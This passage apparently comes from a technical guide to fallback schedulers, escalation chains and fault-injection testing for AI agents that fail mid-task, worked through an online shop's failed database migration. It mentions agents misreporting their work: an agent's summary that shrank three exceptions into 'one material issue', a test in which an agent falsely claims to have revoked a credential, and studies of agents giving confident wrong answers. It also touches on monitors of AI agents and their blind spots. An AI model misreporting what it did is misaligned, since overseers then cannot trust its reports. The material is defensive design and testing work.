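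The recovery manager could make the same mistake with O4, because comparing the tables takes 20 minutes. To avoid this, it can record the database's change counter before the comparison and read it again just before reopening the shop. If the number has changed, the comparison is no longer valid.

An expiry time is a poor substitute for these checks. *Approved Too Late* (2026) measured how often a verdict on an action changed after a delay, in five test environments for software that adjusts itself while running. After eight steps, between 5.3% and 48.4% of verdicts had changed, depending on the environment. A 30-minute limit could therefore be too long for one fallback and needlessly short for another.

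Checking again also creates more work for people. When Bhadane and colleagues replayed 42 cases that they had written themselves, the number of actions sent to a person rose from 5 to 14, out of 43. Their controller identified all 15 approvals that later became invalid. It held 14 of the actions in time and compensated for the other, which had already gone out when the facts changed. The system they compared it with scored zero, but that result is less informative than the increase in work for people, because the system never checked twice and could not have scored higher.

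The length of the list matters too. In five further cases with many irrelevant events, a version that treated every change as relevant made 74 new decisions and withdrew five allowances unnecessarily. The version with a list of relevant facts did neither. But if the designer leaves a relevant fact off the list, a stale approval can get through. For O4, where a mistake could corrupt orders, listing too many facts is safer than listing too few.

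### Choosing a holding state

After the fixed action, the system may have to wait hours for a decision. A good holding state stays safe for the longest likely wait, and the infrastructure can enter it without anyone having to make a judgment. It also keeps every option available, so the system can leave it easily whatever the decision is.

Waymo's driverless taxis show how a holding state can fail when the wait gets longer. In December 2025 a power cut disabled traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask for confirmation before proceeding. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, and the surge of requests created a backlog. Delayed answers added to the congestion on already overwhelmed streets. A car can wait at a junction for a few seconds,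 but not for many minutes. Waymo later told the cars to pull over and park, a much better state for a long wait.

Holding states can also interfere with each other. Stanford CIS, a law-school centre that studies technology, points out that some of the robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the streets could require moving particular cars first. If several agents' machines are waiting for decisions at the same time, one may contain the data that an engineer needs to decide what to do with another.

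For O3, if stopping the machines would erase their local disks, the infrastructure can keep them running and cut their network access, except for one route an engineer can use to inspect them. At €2 an hour each, the four machines would cost €16 between 07:00 and 09:00. Isolation prevents a program on a machine from sending out customer data or changing either database. The program could still delete files on the machine, so isolating a machine is less safe than stopping one whose disks survive.

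For O4, the shop can reopen read-only. Customers can browse the products but can't place orders or see their accounts, because the accounts might show wrong data. The shop loses sales, but it takes no orders that someone would later have to move between databases, so an engineer can restore normal trading by changing one setting. The O4 record must stay open because closing it requires a successful test order, which can't be placed while the shop is read-only.

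Some decisions have no holding state, because waiting settles them. Suppose the payment provider releases customers' reserved money at 08:00 unless the shop collects it. If nobody has decided by then whether to collect payment for a missing order, the reservation lapses. The designer has to get the decision made before 08:00 or choose the outcome in advance. Letting the reservation lapse is probably better than collecting the money, since the shop can ask for payment again if it finds the order.

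### Pause, Defer and Escalate

Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, defines six ways for a control system to intervene in an agent's work beyond allowing or refusing an action. Three of them make the work wait:

| | What ends the wait | What happens if time runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | A stated condition is settled, such as a fresh check of the agent's authority | Work resumes where it stopped |
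| Defer | A condition elsewhere in the system becomes true, such as the end of a security check | The system evaluates the action again and often chooses Pause or Escalate |
| Escalate | A person, an agent with more authority or another workflow answers | The definition includes no time limit |

Pause and Defer require software that can save the agent's state or watch for a condition. Escalate also needs software that stores pending requests, notifies the right person, and feeds the answer back into the work.

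Tallam writes about an agent's proposed actions, but the infrastructure can apply the same methods to its own fallbacks. At 05:30 it could defer reopening the shop until the comparison finishes. If the comparison is still running at 05:45, the infrastructure could escalate to the shop manager.

The last column of the table shows two risks. When a pause times out, the work continues, so the infrastructure must check a dangerous action again before it resumes. Escalate has no time limit of its own, so an unanswered request could keep the shop closed all day.

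A person's answer needs a check as well. In *Faramesh* (2026), a person's approval updates the system's state, and the system then evaluates the action again to decide whether to authorise it. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) shows why this matters with the example of a team that has spent 9 of its 10 credits. Two one-credit requests each pass the check separately, but together they take spending to 11. A slow human review gives other requests more time to use up the budget, so the system must either reserve the credit during the review or check again when the answer arrives.

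An approval should also work only once. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes software that marks an approval as used before the action begins, so a retry can't reuse it. Otherwise a repeated command could reopen the shop after an engineer closed it for a good reason.

### What to hand over

Whoever takes over needs the log, the list of open obligations and a new deadline. The handover should also describe the holding state, how long that state is safe, which choices are allowed, and what the infrastructure will do if no answer comes. A refund might go to another service, such as the payment provider, which needs the same order number and idempotency key on every attempt.

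The log should keep facts separate from the agent's account of them. In the insurance example, the agent had earlier reduced the three exceptions to "one material issue", and a junior underwriter who lacked the authority to approve such a large risk approved the policy from that summary. For the migration, the handover can include the agent's note that "the order history is safe", but it should also show, next to that note, the script's finding that the old database no longer contains that history.

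Sending the handover doesn't discharge the obligation, so the record stays open, and the infrastructure should remain responsible until the recipient accepts. *ADF-EA* (2026), a system for checking agents' work, likewise doesn't count stopping the work as completing it.

A fresh agent also needs its own credential, read-only where possible, and the gateway opens a record for it as it did for O1.

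### A person or a second agent?

A second agent's main advantage is speed. A person on duty can also start quickly, but may take much longer to finish. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) describes an incident at OpenAI in which a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI killed the run 2.5 hours after that. A designer who allows only for the time it takes someone to start responding will underestimate the delay.

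The wait also grows faster than the workload. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, uses a standard queueing formula, which for a single reviewer becomes:

`average wait = share of time busy ÷ (cases handled per hour − cases arriving per hour)`

An engineer who needs 12 minutes per case can handle five an hour. If one case arrives per hour, the average wait is 0.2 ÷ 4 hours, or 3 minutes. If four arrive per hour, it is 0.8 ÷ 1 hours, or 48 minutes. This calculation assumes that cases arrive independently, but one cloud outage can trigger many fallbacks at once. If ten cases arrive together, the last waits 108 minutes.

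Pistillo and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which an incident produces 5,000 flags. Anthropic reports that people review about 50 agent transcripts a week, and at that rate the flags would take almost two years to clear. Reviewers could probably work faster in an emergency, but nobody has shown that they could work fast enough.

Busy reviewers may also check less carefully. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company where engineers nearly doubled the number of code changes they produced by using AI. The number of changes per reviewer doubled, and people increasingly approved them without comment. The rate of reversed changes stayed flat, so the study doesn't show that more bad code got through. *Queue & AI* (2026) similarly finds, in a mathematical model, that a reviewer short of time does best by checking fewer outputs,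 and less thoroughly.

A second agent may repeat the first one's mistakes, and Pistillo and colleagues note that AI monitors can likewise have the same blind spots as the agents they watch. Besanson argues against using a second model call to check an action, because the call adds the same unpredictability that the check is meant to limit. That argument is weaker for the part of an obligation that no fixed rule could settle.

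A human reviewer is more independent, but only if they look at the evidence and not just the agent's summary. Little is known about how often reviewers catch errors in practice. Pistillo and colleagues found no published tests of the human reviewers behind the companies' AI monitors.

Automated systems and people can divide the work. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automated policy and reserving human review for actions that are irreversible, new or have effects outside the organisation. It also recommends a maximum workload per reviewer, above which the system slows down, pauses less important agents or adds reviewers. In the migration, a second agent could search for missing orders, a script could confirm what it finds, and a person would decide about refunds.

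### O5 from the failed migration to the notice

Suppose the agent deleted the order history from the old database before it died. The recovery manager restores the history from a snapshot, but the snapshot is slightly older than the last orders. A script compares the restored database with the order confirmations that the mail service sent before the shop closed:

| Time | What happens | What the infrastructure does |
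|---|---|---|
| 04:30 | The migration reaches the latest safe time to start undoing it | Marks it as failed and begins restoring the order history |
| 05:50 | The script finds 12 orders missing | Opens a record for each order, due at 09:00, and prepares 12 notices |
| 05:51 | The recovery manager is about to delete the partial copy | Finds that the copy may hold missing orders, and keeps it |
| 05:52 | The remainder needs judgment | Sends the handover to a second agent and to the head of customer service, who has until 07:10 to change the notice |
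| 06:15 | The second agent finds five of the orders in the partial copy | Confirms them with a script and asks the engineer on call for approval to restore them |
| 07:05 | The engineer approves | Checks the five orders again, restores them and cancels their notices |
| 07:10 | The head of customer service has not answered | Asks the deputy, who has until 08:30 |
| 08:30 | The deputy has not answered | Confirms that seven orders are still missing, sends the prepared notices and opens records for the promised explanations, due at 17:00 |
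| 08:34 | The mail service reports six deliveries and one rejection | Closes six notice records and asks customer service to phone the seventh customer |
| 09:20 | The head of customer service arrives and accepts the remaining work | Provides the log and the drafts that the second agent has written |
| 16:10 | The head has approved the explanations and remedies, and the mail service reports delivery to six customers | Closes six explanation records and keeps the seventh open until customer service reaches the customer |

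The notices go out at 08:30 because the designer has reserved half an hour for retries and delivery reports. If the head of customer service answered at 08:40 with a better text, that text would be too late for the notices but could still go into the explanation. The seventh notice record becomes violated at 09:00 unless customer service has reached the customer by phone.

### When nobody answers

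Each request in the chain needs a time limit, and the last limit must expire before the latest time the final action can safely start. In the example, the infrastructure has 158 minutes, from 05:52 to 08:30. Adding a third person would leave less time for the other two.

In the chain Besanson describes, an agent that wants to place an order worth €50,000 or more has to wait for a manager. If no manager answers within 600 seconds, the chain ends and the system refuses the order. For O5, refusing to send the notices would leave customers without news of their orders, so the last step has to send something.

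That step also has to work without any further decision. If the chain ends with another call to an engineer and nobody answers, the obligation remains unmet. The final action should therefore pass the same tests as any fixed fallback. For O4, it can reopen the shop read-only, which is safe for as long as the shop can bear the lost sales. For O3, it can copy the disks to cheap storage, check the copy and release the machines, so that the shop keeps its data and avoids months of rent even if the engineer is on holiday.

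O6 does not end this way. The infrastructure can preserve the logs, keep the record open until the engineering lead has dealt with it, and refuse to start another migration before then. This keeps the failure from repeating the next night, but it doesn't provide the explanation that O6 requires.

The chain also mustn't depend on whatever has just failed. During the AWS outage of October 2025, customers could not open or update support cases for almost three hours because a faulty subsystem blocked legitimate users. A shop whose only escalation route was an AWS support case could not have reached anyone during that time. The alert to the engineer should therefore go through a different provider, and the final action should use as few other services as possible.

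## Testing whether obligations are met when the agent fails

A fallback that works in a demonstration may still fail if the agent stops between a request and its reply, or if one outage takes down both the agent and the scheduler. A reviewer can find such problems by causing failures on purpose, which engineers call fault injection, in a copy of the shop with no real customer data. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) traces the practice of deliberately breaking working systems to Netflix's "Simian Army" and applies it to language-model agents.

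### Eight faults to inject

The times below assume that the credential service issues the credential at 01:30, so the revocation should start at 03:20 and finish by 03:30.

| Fault | Expected result | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Kill the agent before and after each tool call | The scheduler revokes the credential and closes the port on time, and every rented machine has a record | A credential, port or machine stays active with no open record |
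| Freeze the agent, and wake it after the fallback has run | The gateway refuses the agent's next request | The woken agent can still change something |
| Make the agent repeat a failing call while its heartbeats continue | The machines stop when the time allowed without verified progress runs out | Heartbeats alone keep the machines running |
| Have the agent falsely report that it revoked the credential | The scheduler finds the credential still valid and revokes it | The record moves to fulfilled |
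| Cut the network around the agent, then between the scheduler and the credential service | After the first cut, the fallback runs on time. After the second, the scheduler keeps retrying and alerts the security officer | The scheduler gives up, or closes the record without confirmation |
| Stop the scheduler from 03:15 to 03:40 | An outside monitor raises an alarm and a second scheduler revokes the credential by 03:30 | Nobody learns of the outage, or the overdue revocation never runs |
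| Delete the credential before 03:20, and create an unrecorded one | The scheduler confirms that the first is gone, and the security officer gets an alert about the second | The scheduler retries forever, or nobody notices the second credential |
| Have the agent ask to switch traffic just as the recovery manager reopens the shop | One action succeeds and the gateway refuses the other | Both succeed, and customers' new orders are in the wrong database |

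The first test stops the agent at three points in each call: before the request leaves the gateway, after the service has acted but before its reply arrives, and after the reply arrives. Testing an agent that makes 50 calls therefore takes 150 runs. The reviewer should switch off the workflow engine's automatic restart for these runs, because a restarted agent may do the follow-up itself and hide a broken fallback.

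A model may choose different calls each night, which makes a failure hard to reproduce. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, avoided this by recording 96 model responses and replaying them under every fault. *ToolMisuseBench* (2026) uses simulated tools and a fixed random seed, so each fault plan repeats exactly. But recorded responses don't change when a fault occurs, so the reviewer also needs some runs with a live model to show how the model reacts.

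Each full-length test of O1 takes two hours, so 150 runs in sequence take 300 hours. Shortening the countdown to two minutes saves most of that time, but a few runs should use the full two hours because some bugs appear only in long runs. For example, the scheduler's own login might expire after an hour.

The plan also needs runs without faults, to show whether the fallback fires when it shouldn't. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) compares each faulted run with the state the same model reaches without a fault. It also compares two fault-free runs, because an agent's results vary even without a fault.

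### Judging each run

A fault planned for a test run may never occur, or may have no effect. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, planned faults for 2,100 runs, but in 118 the agent never made the call that would have triggered one. In another 84, the fault was triggered but changed nothing, because the tool's output contained nothing to corrupt. Counting these runs as passes would make the fallback look better than it is.

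The evidence must come from outside the software under test. Xu kept a separate log at the service that received the agent's actions and compared it with the runtime's own records. For O1, a script can try to log in with the credential. The reviewer should also test with a service that falsely reports success. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) did this with an airline booking tool that reported success without changing the reservation. A credential service that returns "revoked" while the credential still works would show whether the infrastructure checks anything beyond the reply.

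The reviewer should compare the final state of the databases, ports and machines with what the task required, because searching the log for repeated calls can miss much of the harm. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) studied natural failures, in which an agent's code had crashed after some of its changes had taken effect. The agent's recovery did harm in 30 of 143 such cases (a weighted estimate of 24.6%). Twenty of the 30 duplicated something, four destroyed data and six made a wrong change, such as ordering the wrong product. Across the paper's wider sample, a rule that flagged repeated calls detected 75% of the duplications but only 41% of all harm.

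### Four measures

The first two measures divide by the number of obligations that became due, leaving out waived and expired ones:

- On-time share: obligations with independent evidence of discharge by the deadline.
- Missed share: obligations without discharge by the deadline. The report should separate late acts from acts that never happened.
- Duplicate share: of the discharged obligations, those whose act took effect more than once. Li counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it, and a reviewer should do the same.
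- Wrong-firing share: of the fallbacks that fired, those that ran after discharge or a waiver, or because the infrastructure mistook a working agent for a dead one.

Some outcomes will remain unknown, and Xu reports them separately. Suppose that in 200 test runs of O1, the agent revokes the credential on time in 186, the fallback does so in 12, one revocation is late and one outcome is unknown. The obligation is then met in at least 99% of runs and missed in between 0.5% and 1%, depending on the unknown outcome. A safety review should use the 1% figure and note that the agent revoked the credential on time by itself in only 93% of runs.

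Duplicates matter more for O5's notices than for O1's revocation. When Xu tested lost and delayed replies, the simpler versions of the software repeated every alert and ticket update, but never repeated a status change that the service allowed only from a particular earlier status. The command "End maintenance mode if the shop is still in it" is protected from repetition in the same way.

### What fault-injection studies have found

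Li notes that earlier benchmarks, including *Hell or High Water* (2025), measured whether agents completed their tasks but not whether a failed request had taken effect. Several 2026 studies look at effects directly.

Xu injected ten kinds of fault into software that runs agents' tool calls, in 7,513 trials on each of two operating systems. The full version, which had a durable log, idempotency keys and a check with the service after a crash, repeated an effect in none of 200 crash and replay trials. Three simpler versions each repeated an effect in 117. When Xu removed only the check, the software still repeated nothing, but it could not determine what had happened in any of 100 trials in which the crash followed the effect. The test plan therefore has to cover both preventing duplicates and finding out what happened, because software can do the first without the second.

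The full version also marked an action as complete only if it had stored evidence. When Xu made the evidence store fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved. For O1, the scheduler should revoke the credential even if it can't write to the record, and update the record later. The study is a single-author preprint that tests the author's own software on a simulated service.

Kaynar and colleagues tested how well agents recover from faults on their own, using four models, not the strongest available, on tasks with real files and databases. The agents recovered correctly in 19% to 68% of runs, depending on the model, and gave a confident wrong answer in 6% to 26%. Truncated data misled them most often, leading to a wrong answer in 38% of runs. When refused permission, they usually reported the failure honestly. Adding a second model to check answers against the tools' output raised the rate of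 correct recovery from 45.6% to 56.3%.

Looping is common enough to test for separately. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) cites a benchmark in which agents called the same tool at least three times in a row in up to 22.2% of trials. Ordinary retry code can also do damage. In Li's tests, each required effect occurred exactly once in 72% of runs, but that share fell to 50% when client software silently retried failed requests.

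These studies measure how agents and their runtimes handle failed calls. They don't measure how often a separate scheduler meets an obligation after the agent has stopped running, so a designer has to measure that in the shop's own system.

### Shared causes of failure

Suppose the agent misses 5% of its follow-ups and the fallback fails 0.5% of the time. If the two failures are independent, the shop misses 5% × 0.5% = 0.025% of its follow-ups, or one in 4,000.

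Now suppose that a tenth of the agent's failures have a cause that also disables the fallback, such as a network outage. The missed share becomes:

`0.05 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.005) = 0.005225`

The shop misses about 0.52%, or one in 190, which is roughly 21 times worse. Cutting the fallback's independent failure rate from 0.5% to 0.1% barely helps, as the shop would still miss 0.50%. Halving the failures from shared causes lowers the figure to 0.27%.

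The reviewer should list everything that the agent and the fallback both need, such as a cloud region, a login service, a network address service or a deployment system. The tests should also inject a failure of each item.

### How many runs are enough

If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failure in 300 independent runs is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when *p* is about 1%. A reviewer who sees 300 successes can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%, which is 40 times the 0.025% calculated above. Showing directly that the rate is below 0.025%, with the same confidence, would take about 12,000 runs without a failure.

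Making the agent fail in every run is much more efficient, because the reviewer then only has to show that the fallback fails at most 0.5% of the time, which takes about 600 successes. But multiplying that rate by the agent's 5% failure rate is valid only if the injected failures resemble real ones. For example, killing the process 600 times doesn't test whether the fallback works during a network outage that also stops the scheduler.

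If a tenth of real agent failures disable the fallback, 28 test runs that reproduce the causes of real failures in their usual proportions have a 95% chance of exposing the problem. The shop's incident reports are a good source for those causes.

The runs must also be independent. Xu's 7,513 trials reuse 24 cases, and he warns against treating them as thousands of separate pieces of evidence. Li corrects for similar repetition with a formula for the effective number of runs:

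`effective runs = runs ÷ (1 + (runs per scenario − 1) × correlation)`

Suppose the reviewer repeats each of ten scenarios 30 times, and results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.5. The 300 runs then provide as much information as about 19 independent runs, so 300 successes rule out only failure rates above roughly 14%. The reviewer would learn more by adding new scenarios than by repeating old ones.

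### When the scheduler itself fails

Commercial schedulers and workflow services have failed in several ways that the test plan should reproduce:

- Long delays. Inngest's *Incident report for April 15, 2026* (2026) describes delays to all customers' runs over about 19 hours. The service lost no events and eventually completed every run, but a two-hour deadline could have passed long before. In Temporal's *Small number of customers in AWS us-west-2 may experience delayed execution* (2026), more than 11 hours separate the first notice of stuck schedules from the resolution.
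- A bad deployment. Some tasks due at midnight failed to run on time because a deployment overlapped with them, according to PlayFab's *Scheduled tasks failed to start* (2025). They succeeded at the next scheduled run, five minutes later or more.
- Bad data at startup. Jitterbit's *Root Cause Analysis* (2024) blames an incorrect value in a time-zone file for a scheduler that would not restart after an upgrade.
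- A faulty backup path. In the incident that Upstash's *QStash US Region* (2026) describes, a bug sent the scheduler back to old code that engineers had kept as a fallback. This left the old and new systems with inconsistent schedules.
- A silent alarm. A vendor notice reproduced in Pingoru's *Coalesce incident* (2025) says that jobs failed to start for nearly seven hours, and that the emails meant to report those failures did not go out either.

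One disruption can also disable several protections at once. Heroku's *Incident Review* (2025) reports that a database failure at its cloud provider affected monitoring, provisioning and networking, and that Heroku's reliance on a single region made the outage worse. These reports show how schedulers fail but not how often, because they don't include the number of schedules that ran normally.

### Does a fallback make people or agents careless?

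A developer who knows that the scheduler will revoke the credential may put less effort into making the agent revoke it. Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, argue that easy, reliable recovery could lead developers to weaken the checks made before an agent acts. Economists call this moral hazard. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) raises a similar concern about users, who might monitor their agents less if someone else can reverse the damage. Neither work measures the effect, and Bhatia and Neuman acknowledge that researchers still dispute the effect in road safety, where the idea is decades old.

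*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) provides the closest evidence about agents. It repeated part of an experiment with a reversible action. Four of 13 agents went ahead more often in one condition, by 21 to 44 percentage points, and three did in another, by 29 to 38 points. So some models seem to take more risks when they can undo an action, but the experiment did not include a fallback run by separate infrastructure.

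*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tested whether agents would give up points to check for a danger to another agent. When the points required for a check rose from 0.15 to 0.40, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of checking fell from 98.9% to 4.4%. This shows that some models respond strongly to incentives, though the game had no safety net to protect the other agent when a model didn't check.

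The evidence for people is weaker still. In a survey of developers, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all AI-generated code often approved some kinds of agent action without close review. They may have relied on the later code review, but the figure doesn't show whether they did. Frequently approving actions this way was more common among developers who knew of an incident or a concerning practice (70%, compared with 43% of the others), perhaps because heavy users of agents both hear about more incidents and approve more actions.

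For O1, even with the shared causes above, carelessness would have to raise the agent's miss rate from 5% to about 48% before the shop missed as many revocations as it would without a fallback. Carelessness is a more serious concern for O5, because the prepared notice is a poor substitute for an explanation.

The shop can measure how mentioning the fallback in the agent's instructions affects missed follow-ups by running the same agent with and without the mention. About 430 runs of each kind give the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in missed follow-ups from 5% to 10%. In daily use, the infrastructure should log every time a fallback fires, even if no harm follows. Bhatia and Neuman would also permanently lower the responsible agent's reputation score. That seems too harsh when the cause was a power cut, so an engineer should record the cause before the score is lowered.

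### What the shop now has to trust

Once the infrastructure is responsible for O1, the shop depends on the gateway to open a record for every credential, on the scheduler to keep time, and on the credential service to carry out the order and report the result accurately. It also depends on the people who can change any of this software. The scheduler's access creates a new danger, since an attacker who controlled the scheduler could stop every machine the shop rents. Its permissions should therefore cover only the actions in registered fallbacks.

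Several checks can reveal a failure before it matters:

- A test obligation. Every five minutes, a harmless credential comes due for revocation and no agent revokes it. A monitor with a different provider then tries to use it.
- A comparison of lists. A script compares the credentials, open ports and machines that exist with the open records, and reports any without a record.
- Lateness. The monitor tracks how long after its set time each fallback starts, because a growing delay may precede a full outage.
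- The agent's own record. A fall in the share of obligations that the agent discharges itself may mean that someone has begun to rely on the fallback.

If a test credential outlives its deadline, the gateway should stop issuing new credentials until the scheduler works again, so that no new obligation arises without a way to enforce it. There may be little time to revoke an existing credential. If the scheduler stops at 03:19, the monitor may not detect the failure until 03:24, six minutes before O1's deadline. That is too little time to rely on waking the security officer, so a second scheduler with another provider should trigger the revocation.

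The monitor can fail too, so it should send heartbeats to a paging service that alerts an engineer if the heartbeats stop. Once a month, the reviewer can switch the monitor off without warning and time how long it takes for someone to call.
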